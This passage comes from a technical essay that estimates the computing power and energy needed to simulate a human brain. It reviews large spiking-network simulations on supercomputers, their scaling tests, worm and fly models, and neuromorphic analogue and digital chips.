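Byrnes also sees no need to reprocess old time steps. A program can store the effects of past activity in a few variables, as the leaky neuron does with its voltage, and it can skip synapses that have received no recent spikes. Altogether, he thinks these changes cut Dettmers's figure by a factor of about 50,000, though he doesn't offer an estimate of his own.

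Byrnes's criticism of the multiplication seems right, and Carlsmith reports a similar argument from Dario Amodei. In Carlsmith's example, simulating a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 operations without branches and 1,120 with ten branches that each transform their own total. But Carlsmith notes that if a program has to update the branches every millisecond, 100 branches per neuron could raise an estimate based on spikes about a hundredfold. Neither Byrnes's argument nor Amodei's rules out complicated chemistry inside the branches.

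The estimates in the last few rows are so high partly because molecules move without the brain having to spend energy on it, whereas a program has to calculate each movement. The laws of physics require at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules to erase one bit of information at body temperature, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain's abilities takes more operations than limits of this kind imply, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

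The highest figure in the table is 10^30 times the lowest, but the extra detail raises only the constant factor. That factor can still make a simulation infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of individual atoms usually cover only billionths of a second or less, and they consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to be useful.

### The largest computers

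The most useful current figures come from two scenarios by Zanichelli and colleagues. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments described by Hodgkin–Huxley equations and includes short-term changes at synapses. Neither includes the lasting changes that form new memories or the effects of glia, the brain's other main type of cell.

The summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) of memory. A mouse brain would need 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and by these figures it would need 1,000 to 2,000 times as much computing.

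These figures assume that the program updates everything at every time step. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce the computing by a few orders of magnitude, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The saving would be smaller in densely connected networks with many spikes, and GPU software still has little support for this method.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American national laboratory, has a measured speed of 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. On these figures, it has enough memory for a human brain but only about a sixth of the computing power. Clusters built for AI have more computing power. The original version of xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s using 16-bit numbers, ten times the requirement. Companies have since built larger clusters, so even more computing power is available in 2026.

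| Requirement | H100 GPUs needed for the arithmetic, at peak speed |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's median, 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Dettmers, 10^21 | 1 million |
| Metabolism, 10^25 | 10 billion |

At the low end of the estimates, memory requires more GPUs than arithmetic does. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing 1 to 3 petabytes takes 12,500 to 37,500 of them. A single GPU at peak speed could handle the arithmetic for Carlsmith's median estimate, but storing 10^14 synaptic strengths at one byte each would take 1,250. A real simulation would also run well below peak speed, because GPUs are idle much of the time while data is being moved.

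The largest clusters probably have enough computing power and memory to run a model of a human brain at this level of detail, but the data to fill that model doesn't exist. Nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole human brain, let alone measured their strengths. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

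## What have large brain simulations cost so far?

Researchers have been running networks of simulated neurons on supercomputers for more than a decade, and the largest now have as many neurons as a human brain. These human-sized runs would never have finished if the overhead grew exponentially with the number of neurons, as one version of the argument claims.

In the table, the real-time factor is the computing time divided by the biological time simulated, so at a factor of 65, one second of brain activity takes 65 seconds to compute. "Simple" means leaky integrate-and-fire neurons or similar ones, and "detailed" means neurons with many compartments and ion channels. A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.

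| Published | Machine | Network | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | K computer, 82,944 nodes | Random network | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Simple | 2,482 |
| 2021 | One server with 128 cores | 1 mm² of cortex | about 77,000 | 300 million | Simple | 0.7 |
| 2022 | Cluster with 14,012 GPUs | Human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple | 65 to 119 |
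| 2025 | 32 GPUs | Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Simple | 15 |
| 2025 | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed | about 32 |
| 2026 | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Simple | Not reported |

The 2022 network had 46 times as many neurons as the 2014 one and ran up to 38 times faster. But it ran on better hardware, used longer time steps and had far fewer synapses per neuron, so comparing the rows doesn't show how the amount of computation grows with network size.

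### Growing the machine with the network

Computer scientists measure that growth with a weak-scaling test. They run a small network on a few nodes, then enlarge both the network and the machine, keeping the number of neurons per node constant. The run time stays the same if the total work is proportional to the number of neurons. If the work instead grows with the square of that number, doubling both the network and the machine doubles the run time.

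Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran brain simulations on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that was still the world's fastest in November 2026 (Ma, 2026, *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*). Their smallest run used 144 nodes. The largest used 128 times as many and simulated all 86 billion neurons of the human brain. Computation time stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, while the time spent waiting for messages rose moderately.

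The largest run was 91% as efficient as the smallest, so simulating 128 times as many neurons took about 140 times as much processor time. Processor time therefore grew roughly as the 1.02 power of the network's size. If it had doubled with every additional 670 million neurons, which is about the size of the smallest network, the full brain would have taken about 10^38 times as much processor time as the smallest network.

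Feng and colleagues don't say how much biological time their runs simulated, so the real-time factor is unknown. This omission doesn't affect the growth curve if every run simulated the same amount of time.

Other simulators scale similarly. RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) describes a simulator called MONET whose run time on the Fugaku supercomputer stayed nearly constant as the number of nodes grew by orders of magnitude. The largest network it simulated had 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses.

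The curves are flat partly because of how brains are wired. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, explain that the network under a square millimetre of cortex is about the smallest in which each neuron can have a realistic 10,000 synapses while any two neurons have a 10% chance of being connected. Each neuron in a larger network has no more synapses than this, so it connects to a smaller share of the others. Beyond that size, the total number of synapses grows in proportion to the number of neurons rather than to its square.

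### When growth was worse than linear

The simulation on Japan's K computer used a less efficient design. Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, filled the machine's memory with 1.86 billion neurons, each with about 6,000 synapses. (The often-quoted figure of 1.7 billion comes from the 2013 announcement.) The program took 13 minutes to build the network and 41 minutes to simulate one second of activity.

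They also ran the same kind of network with only 11,250 neurons on a single processor core, which took 35.5 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds of processor time per neuron. On the K computer, which had more than 660,000 cores, each neuron took about 0.9 seconds of processor time, or 280 times as much.

The difference comes partly from different processors and partly from the design. Every node received every spike in the network and had to check whether any of its neurons were connected to the one that had fired. With 1.86 billion neurons firing 4.5 times per second, each node received more than 8 billion spikes per simulated second, most of them irrelevant to most of its neurons. Doubling both the network and the machine doubles the number of spikes and the number of nodes that have to check them, so the total work of checking spikes quadruples.

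That is polynomial growth, and better software has since removed much of it. CerebroSim sends a spike only to the processes that need it, and bundles spikes going the same way. Bundling helps because the average message in the human-sized network is only 357 bytes long, while the links between nodes work best with packets of several thousand bytes. A spike also takes an average of about 76 of the simulation's time steps to travel down an axon, so the program can often send it while the processors are working on something else. These changes made the simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version that used standard communication methods.

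Moving data still limits the simulation's speed. LineShine sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s in the full run, about 1% of its nodes' theoretical peak.

These tests are strong evidence that the work does not grow exponentially with the number of neurons, at least for simple models. None of them varied the precision of the numbers, so they are not evidence for or against complexity blowup, where the work grows with the number of bits.

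### How far from real time?

A small enough network can already run faster than the tissue it represents. The standard test case is the cortical microcircuit, a model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. Dasbach and colleagues used the same model to test how coarsely synapses can be represented.

In 2018, the fastest run with NEST, a widely used simulation program, had a real-time factor of 2.47. Three years later, Kurth and colleagues reduced it to about 0.7 on one ordinary server with 128 cores, and to between 0.5 and 0.6 on two such servers. They used 64-bit numbers and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and they didn't tailor the program to this network.

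Much of the gain came from newer hardware with more cores in each server, because passing messages between nodes had slowed the older system. Within one processor, going from 32 cores to 64 more than doubled the speed, since each core had less of the network to keep in its own fast memory. When cores had to share that memory, the simulation suddenly slowed down. *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021) also found that communication was a major bottleneck, both for this model and for a larger one of the macaque cortex.

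Kurth and colleagues also found that the server drew about 530 watts and that the simulation used about 0.33 microjoules each time a spike crossed a synapse. A patch of cortex this size has roughly a billion such events per second, so simulating one second of activity took about 330 joules. If the brain has 10^14 synapses and they share its 20 watts equally, the 300 million in the model would use 60 microwatts in real tissue. The simulation therefore used something like 5 million times as much energy as the tissue, even though it ran faster. This overhead is very large, but it is a constant factor. At the same energy per synapse, simulating a whole brain in real time would take about 110 megawatts, plus the power needed to send spikes over longer distances.

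Larger networks take longer to simulate. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 areas of the macaque's visual cortex, and each second of simulated activity took about 15 seconds to compute. Their model represents each area by a one-square-millimetre patch, and each patch ran on its own GPU.

For the human brain, the best published real-time factors come from the team at Fudan University that built *Digital Twin Brain*. According to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), a network of 86 billion neurons ran at a factor of 65 when neurons fired about 7 times per second, and at 119 when they fired about 30 times per second. Roughly quadrupling the number of spikes less than doubled the run time, so much of the computation doesn't depend on spikes. To get this speed, the team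 used a model that needs less computation than the K computer's, with about 560 synapses per neuron instead of 6,000 and time steps ten times as long.

A simulation that runs 65 times slower than real time is fast enough for studying a few seconds of activity, but too slow for studying how a brain develops, because simulating the first 20 years of a life would take 1,300 years.

Golosio and colleagues project from memory requirements that JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and used 1,024 GPUs of another machine. For larger sizes, they had four GPUs build their own shares of the network as if the rest existed, which tests whether the network would fit in memory but not how fast it would run.

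### What biological detail costs

All of the human-sized runs use simple neurons. The largest detailed simulation is much smaller and covers the cortex of a mouse. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle presented it in November 2025. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the developers' page for Neulite, the program they wrote. Each neuron is a branching tree of compartments, and the program calculates the flow of ions and the voltage in each compartment, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

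The macaque model is a useful comparison for the mouse model because it has almost the same number of synapses. It used 32 GPUs for 15 seconds per simulated second, or 480 processor-seconds. The mouse model used 145,728 of Fugaku's processors for 32 seconds per simulated second, or about 4.7 million processor-seconds. That is nearly 10,000 times as much processor time, for about twice as many neurons. One of the GPUs is more powerful than one of Fugaku's processors, and neither program uses its machine perfectly efficiently, so the extra detail probably multiplies the computation needed by a factor in the thousands.

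The gap between detailed and simple neurons is larger when measured in arithmetic operations. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the mouse simulation. If it sustained that speed for the 32 seconds it took to simulate one second of activity, each neuron required about 26 billion operations. A simple neuron in the K computer's program takes about 10 operations per time step, or 100,000 per simulated second with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A detailed neuron therefore needs about 260,000 times as much arithmetic. The difference in processor time is smaller because processors running simple models sit idle while waiting for data.

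If human neurons took as much arithmetic to simulate as these mouse neurons, simulating one second of activity in 86 billion of them would take about 2 × 10^21 operations. LineShine would need about 17 minutes to do this at the speed it reached in the official benchmark, and much longer at the 1% efficiency of the CerebroSim run.

### What counts as simulating a brain?

A program can run 86 billion model neurons without reproducing anything a brain does. Neuroscientists argued about this publicly in 2009, when Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain, two years after claiming to have simulated a mouse's. Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Lausanne, sent IBM's chief technology officer an angry letter and copied in reporters. He called the announcement a "scam" and the simulation "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation". *Another Perspective on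 Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt in Scientific American from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, describes the dispute.

Kunkel and colleagues credit IBM with the largest spiking simulation before their own, a network of 1.62 billion neurons with about 5,700 synapses each. Markram complained that IBM's neurons were too simple. His own model neurons had hundreds of compartments each and reproduced the electrical behaviour of many cell types that his laboratory had measured.

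Seung thinks Markram's attack "cast doubt on the whole enterprise", including Blue Brain, because neither project had a clear standard for success. Anyone can solve a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. Blue Brain also had to guess how its neurons were connected, so it assumed that synapses form at random wherever the fibres of two neurons touch. Other researchers had already found this rule to be wrong in some cases. In 2009, Markram promised a simulation of a human brain within ten years, but he didn't deliver it.

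Markram was right that a network isn't a cat's brain just because it has enough neurons, but more detailed neurons wouldn't have made it one either if the wiring was wrong. Seung's criterion for a good simulation requires both a connectome (a map of all the connections between neurons) and an accurate model of each type of neuron.

By that standard, even the newest human-sized simulations are far from reproducing a brain. Feng and colleagues used MRI scans to divide the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and estimate how strongly each block connects to the others. A block of cortex contains almost 900,000 neurons on average, and scans don't show how the neurons within it are connected. The program connects them at random, following the statistics of a microcircuit model. The synapses never change, so the network can't learn.

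Storing 100 trillion synapses takes an enormous amount of memory, so CerebroSim can discard them and recreate them whenever a neuron fires, using a random number generator that always gives the same sequence from the same starting number. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 22% of its previous level. The method works only because the simulated synapses are random to begin with. In a real brain, synapse strengths depend on what the animal has learned, and no short formula can regenerate them, so an emulation of a particular person would have to store them all.

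The simulation's output has barely been tested against real brains. Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four blocks under normal and epileptic conditions, and describe the epileptic firing as more irregular and clustered, but they don't compare either pattern with recordings of real spikes. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between simulations like theirs and functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. RIKEN reports somewhat more testing for MONET, whose network produced beta and gamma waves like those of a resting brain. This is a weak test because very different networks can produce such waves.

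### A worm and a fly

Nobody has fully emulated the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, even though it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had a map of their connections since the 1980s. This suggests that brain emulation is limited by more than computing power.

Simulating a worm's 302 neurons would take very little computing. The single core in Kunkel and colleagues' test could run 302 simple neurons in about real time, even with 6,000 synapses on each, far more than a worm's neurons have. Even if each neuron were as detailed as those in the mouse model, all 302 would need about 8 trillion operations per second, which is within the theoretical peak of one of the GPUs the Fudan team used.

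In 2012, Seung blamed missing data. Most of the worm's neurons don't spike, so the usual simple models don't apply, and recording from them was harder than recording from mouse or even human neurons. The map also didn't show which synapses excite the next cell and which inhibit it. The worm has about 100 types of neuron among its 302 cells, so nearly every pair of neurons may need its own model. By then, researchers had simulated small parts of the nervous system, which helped explain some simple behaviours.

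A fruit fly's brain is hundreds of times larger, but in some ways it has been easier to model. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues turned a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections into a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The map showed which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses, and predictions of the transmitter each neuron releases indicated whether it excites or inhibits. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, and the model runs on a laptop.

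When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and the researchers confirmed this by activating those neurons with light in living flies. When they activated the model's touch-sensitive neurons from the antennae, it predicted the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae.

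This is some of the best evidence against the premise that exact analogue values matter. The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, their different ion channels and the direct electrical connections between them, and it still gets several behaviours right. But feeding and grooming are short reflexes, in which signals pass through a few layers of cells. The model doesn't learn, and it lacks the slower chemical signals that change with hunger or sleep, so it may do much worse on behaviour that depends on learning or on those signals.

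### Digital twins

Another way to deal with the missing data is to adjust a model until its output matches one person's brain scans. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains* (2026) defines a digital twin as a copy of one brain that can learn, adapt and respond like the original. The projects that use the name have so far been less ambitious.

The Fudan team uses data assimilation, a technique that weather forecasters also use. The program runs the network, predicts what an fMRI scanner would measure, compares the prediction with a real scan, and corrects the model's parameters. A scan provides one measurement for each small block of tissue every 0.8 seconds. Each block contains a huge number of neurons, so many different synapse settings would fit the same scan equally well.

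The team also checked the simulation's accuracy by running a small test network both inside the large one and separately on ordinary processors. Errors tended to grow in longer runs, but the team considered them acceptable over the 0.8 seconds between scans. That may be accurate enough to reproduce typical behaviour, but not to follow an exact trajectory, which would require agreement over much longer periods.

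Stanford University announced a project in November 2026 to model the brain without simulating its neurons. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the project will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, the result would be a simulation and not an emulation, because it would learn to match the brain's outputs without reproducing their causes. It could be useful in medicine, but its success or failure wouldn't show how much computing a brain made of simulated neurons needs.

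### Computing or data?

Lack of data is clearly the obstacle to simulating the worm, while good data on the fly was enough to make useful predictions on a laptop. For the human brain, both data and computing power are lacking, but to different degrees. Simulations with simple neurons already run at about 1/65 of real time, so matching the brain's speed would take a machine and software that together are about 65 times faster, or more with a realistic number of synapses. Detailed neurons would need thousands of times more computing than simple ones. Faster chips and better software have closed similarly large gaps before, but no increase in computing power would supply a map of the brain's synapses and their strengths.

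Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote the mouse study, told GeekWire that simulations at the scale of a monkey's brain are now technically within reach, but that making them biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building. Feng and colleagues call the scarcity of detailed recordings a key challenge, because no existing technique captures spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity together.

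RIKEN cites forecasts of a whole-brain simulation of a mouse around 2030 and of a non-human primate around 2040, with the human brain to follow once computers are about ten times more powerful. These dates seem late, given that networks with as many neurons as a human brain have been running since 2022 (see the table at the start of this section). The forecasts make sense only if they refer to simulations built on measurements of real brains, because those measurements take much longer to collect than a supercomputer takes to build.

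## What does brain-inspired hardware show?

Supercomputer simulations measure only the digital side of the comparison. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits are laid out like networks of neurons and synapses, allow a more direct test because some use analogue circuits and others digital ones. If analogue physics gave an exponential advantage, the analogue chips' lead over the digital ones would grow exponentially with network size.

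### A circuit that obeys the neuron's equation

A capacitor is a component that stores electric charge. Its voltage V changes at a rate equal to the current flowing into it divided by its capacitance C. If a resistor R lets some of the charge leak away while an input current I flows in, then

C dV/dt = −V/R + I

Multiplying by R gives τ dV/dt = −V + RI, where τ = RC. This is the equation of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, so the capacitor's voltage follows the model's curve without any time steps. Another component compares the voltage with a threshold and, when the voltage reaches it, sends out a pulse and resets the capacitor. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) calls this approach "physical modeling".

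The designer sets the speed by choosing τ. A capacitance of 1 picofarad and a resistance of 10 million ohms give a τ of 10 microseconds, a thousandth of the 10 milliseconds in the earlier worked example. That neuron reached its threshold after 6.93 milliseconds, and its electronic version would reach it in 6.93 microseconds. Matching the brain's pace is harder, because it requires either large capacitors, which take up chip area, or extremely small currents.

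BrainScaleS, a family of machines from Heidelberg University, takes advantage of this speed. The first generation typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology and the second 1,000 times faster. Only part of each machine is analogue. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues, 2018) describes a second-generation prototype in which each synapse stores its strength as a 6-bit number. When a spike arrives, the synapse sends the neuron a pulse of current proportional to that number. The spikes travel as digital messages.

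As with other analogue computers, a bigger network needs more circuits but no more time. The machine's speed advantage over a digital computer with a fixed number of processors therefore grows with the network, but only in proportion to the number of neurons and synapses. The advantage need not grow if the digital computer is given more processors, just as the analogue machine is given more circuits.

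### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

Other analogue chips do the multiplying and adding for artificial neural networks, as Hinton hoped to do. They use a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing. In phase-change memory, for example, each resistor is a speck of material that is partly crystalline and partly disordered. Tang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Drift-free memory material for wide-temperature neuromorphic computing* that the ratio of crystalline to disordered material sets the resistance, so each resistor can be set to any of several values.

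Suppose two rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the devices connecting them to one column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens. By Ohm's law, the currents are 0.2 × 10 = 2 microamps and 0.1 × 30 = 3 microamps. By Kirchhoff's current law, they add where they meet, so the column carries 5 microamps. The devices that store the weights as conductances also do the multiplication, so the weights never leave the memory.

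A grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million multiplications at once. A single digital processor would do them one after another, but a chip with a million digital multipliers could also do them at once, then sum the results in ten rounds of pairwise addition. In both the grid and this chip, the number of parts grows as the square of the number of rows.

Ulmann and colleagues describe a more striking use of the same grid, in which amplifiers feed its outputs back into it. The circuit then settles on the solution to a system of equations in a time that, ideally, doesn't depend on the number of equations. The standard digital method takes roughly n³ operations for n equations, or about a billion for 1,000. The gap is large but polynomial, and the circuit needs n² devices. It also works badly on equations whose solutions are sensitive to small errors in the conductances.

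### BrainScaleS against a desktop processor

Wunderlich and colleagues taught an on-chip network of 32 analogue neurons and 1,024 synapses to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. The network received the ball's position as spikes, and the neuron that fired most determined where the paddle went. The team also ran the same task in NEST, the program used for several of the microcircuit simulations. Fifty thousand rounds of learning took 25 seconds on the chip and 40 minutes in NEST on one core of a desktop processor.

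Most of that 96-fold difference doesn't come from the analogue neurons. The software took about 50 milliseconds per round, but it spent only 1.2 to 4.3 milliseconds simulating neurons. It spent the rest calculating changes to the synapses, in code that the team hadn't optimised for speed. The chip's neurons took 0.22 milliseconds, so they were about 5 to 20 times as fast as the simulated ones.

The difference in energy was larger. The chip used about 23 microjoules per round in total, while the processor used at least 29 to 106 millijoules for the neurons alone, or roughly 1,300 to 4,600 times as much. The chip's figure leaves out the other components on its circuit board. A general-purpose processor drawing 24 watts is also an inefficient way to simulate 32 neurons.

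In this experiment, the simulated network never learned the game without noise, because it didn't explore enough different moves. The chip's circuits are naturally noisy, so it explored without any extra work. Adding artificial noise allowed the software to learn too, but made the neurons 3.6 times slower to simulate. This measures how much imitating analogue randomness slows a digital computer. The slowdown is a constant factor, since the program draws random numbers for each neuron at each time step.

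### The same patch of cortex on different machines

For larger networks, the best comparison uses the cortical microcircuit, the standard model of a square millimetre of cortex. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects results from many machines. The table below shows some of them, along with the analogue result from *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024), which used a much smaller version of the network. FPGAs are chips whose digital circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture.

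| Machine | Circuits | Year | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 6 boards | Digital | 2018 | 20 | 4.4 microjoules |
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | Digital | 2019 | 1 | 0.6 microjoules |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | Digital | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.074 microjoules |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | Digital | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.048 microjoules |
| BrainScaleS-1 (small version) | Mostly analogue | 2024 | 0.0001 | under 0.012 microjoules |

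SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester, consists of many small, low-power processors that exchange spikes as short messages. In the first test it had to run 20 times slower than real time, because the software spread the neurons badly across the processors. A year later, Rhodes and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, reached real time with the same chips but twice as many boards, and cut the energy per event to about a seventh. A single software redesign therefore changed the result by more than most differences between rival machines.

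BrainScaleS-1 is 500 times faster than the FPGAs by real-time factor, but the full model didn't fit, so Schmidt and colleagues cut the model to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, less than 1% of the original number of synapses. Synaptic events per second are a fairer measure. BrainScaleS-1 handles 162 billion and the FPGAs 19 billion, so the analogue machine is about 8.5 times as fast, and it uses at most a quarter of the energy per event.

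This comparison may understate what analogue circuits can do, since the BrainScaleS-1 chip uses manufacturing technology from 1999 and the FPGAs use technology from 2010. On the other hand, it leaves out the time it takes to set up an experiment and read out the results. Schmidt and colleagues simulated a year of activity in 53 minutes, a speed no digital machine in the table could approach. But an experiment covering 10 seconds of activity takes about 10 seconds in total, even though the network runs for only a thousandth of a second.

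### The chip that was "478 times faster"

In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese chip was up to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100 GPU (Chik, 2026, *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*). Peking University, which led the research, went further with the headline *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026). A reader could easily conclude that an analogue chip had simulated a brain hundreds of times faster than a digital one.

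*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), by Cai, Tao and colleagues, tests the chip on cortical surface reconstruction, which means building a three-dimensional mesh of the brain's folds. The chip doesn't simulate neurons; a "neural dynamical system" is an equation that contains an artificial neural network. Here the network determines how a surface should change shape, and the chip applies the changes in small steps, checking the error and adjusting the step size as it goes.

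Some of this work is analogue. A phase-change cell's conductance drifts predictably after the cell is set, and the chip uses this drift for calculations that would otherwise need repeated digital operations, according to People's Daily Online's *世界初のニューロダイナミクスチップが誕生* (2026). Other cells store the network's weights and multiply by them. But the chip also has a 50 MHz clock and moves through its equation step by step, as a digital program does.

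The speedups of 50 to 478 times are in total task time relative to the A100, a GPU from 2020, and combine hardware measurements with simulations of the chip. Against other specialised hardware for the same kind of calculation, the chip was 3.8 to 36 times as fast and used 12 to 25 times less power. The speedups over the GPU are about 13 times as large at both ends of the range, so if the two ranges cover the same tests, a factor of about 13 comes from using specialised hardware and only the rest from this chip's design. None of these figures measures how the chip's lead changes with the size of the problem.

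### Energy per synaptic event

A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse. In the brain it uses about 26 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule), according to *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020). Each spike uses another 60,000 femtojoules, which adds 6 femtojoules per event when spread over a neuron's 10,000 synapses. Senk and colleagues cite a range of 19 to 760 femtojoules per event.

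| System | Neuron circuits | Energy per synaptic event | Measured on | Multiple of 26 femtojoules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin3 | Digital | 5.5 picojoules | Small test network | 210 |
| TrueNorth | Digital | 26 picojoules | Network on one chip | 1,000 |
| Neurogrid | Analogue | 941 picojoules | Network on the system | 36,000 |
| BrainScaleS-1 | Analogue | under 12,000 picojoules | Small microcircuit | under 460,000 |
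| neuroAIx | Digital | 48,000 picojoules | Full microcircuit | 1.8 million |
| RTX 4090 GPU | Digital | 74,000 picojoules | Full microcircuit | 2.8 million |
| SpiNNaker | Digital | 600,000 picojoules | Full microcircuit | 23 million |

The two lowest figures are for digital chips, and IBM's digital TrueNorth used about 1/36 as much energy as Stanford's analogue Neurogrid. *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array* (Aamir and colleagues, 2018) provides the TrueNorth and Neurogrid figures, and *Darwin3* (2023) provides the first row.

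The rows don't all include the same energy, though. The Darwin3 team accounted separately for the power the chip uses when idle, so 5.5 picojoules appears to be only the extra energy for each event. The microcircuit figures divide all the power by the number of events. Leaving out idle power can make a large difference. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) reports that it made up 58% to 88% of the total in measured tests of Intel's Loihi 2.

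The energy per event also depends on speed. The BrainScaleS-1 figure assumes that the whole system draws 2 kilowatts. At 10,000 times the speed of biology, the system processes 162 billion events per second with that power. If the circuits ran at the brain's pace and the system still drew 2 kilowatts, each event would take 10,000 times as much energy, about 120 microjoules, far more than on any digital machine in the table.

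Published energy claims for spiking networks are often too optimistic. Oh and Lee surveyed 17 recent papers and found that 13 estimated energy by counting additions and assuming about 0.9 picojoules for each. None had measured its network on neuromorphic hardware. On a real chip, every event also requires reading a weight from memory, which Oh and Lee estimate takes about 26 times as much energy as the addition. They calculate that three published networks would use at least 10 to 26 times the reported energy on Loihi 2, and probably 30 to 78 times. These figures are also estimates, from a simulator whose prediction was close for one published Loihi 2 result but more than ten times too low for another.

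### Where the gains come from

Neuromorphic chips differ from ordinary computers in at least four ways. Some use analogue physics, and most keep memory next to the circuits that use it, do work only when a spike arrives, and specialise in one kind of calculation. Digital chips can also do the last three, so only the gains from analogue physics are evidence for the argument about the brain's analogue operation.

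Moving data accounts for much of the difference between GPUs and brains. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, or 0.029 to 0.29 picojoules per operation. Of 170 digital AI chips, some that use 4- or 8-bit numbers already reach 3.5 trillion operations per joule. The GPU in the table used 74,000 picojoules per synaptic event, about 250,000 times as much energy as one operation on those chips. Most of that extra energy goes to fetching weights, updating every neuron at every time step, and powering circuits that are waiting for data. Digital arithmetic can't account for most of it, because those chips are digital too.

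AI chips reach such high efficiency partly through batching, or loading each weight once and using it for many users' requests. If loading the weights takes energy k and processing each request takes m, a batch of b requests takes m + k/b per request, so loading adds very little when batches are large. A simulation of one brain can't benefit from batching, because each synapse's strength applies only to that brain's own spikes. Putting memory beside the processor helps with such a simulation, whether the processor is analogue or digital.

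Hardware also saves a lot of energy by working only when spikes arrive, but this doesn't require analogue circuits. Loihi 2, TrueNorth and SpiNNaker are all digital, and they send messages only when a neuron fires.

The case for analogue physics itself rests mainly on how efficiently analogue circuits do arithmetic. Hasler (2016), in *Opportunities in Physical Computing driven by Analog Realization*, reports that they can multiply and add about 1,000 times as efficiently as custom digital circuits. But she compares 12-bit analogue arithmetic with 32-bit digital arithmetic. Schoolbook multiplication takes about seven times as much work with 32 bits as with 12, which explains part of the gap. Digital chips have also improved, and the best ones in Olin-Ammentorp's survey perform more than a hundred times as many operations per joule as the digital circuits in Hasler's comparison, largely because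 they use fewer bits. Her analogue figure is only a few times higher than theirs, though analogue circuits have presumably improved since 2016 too.

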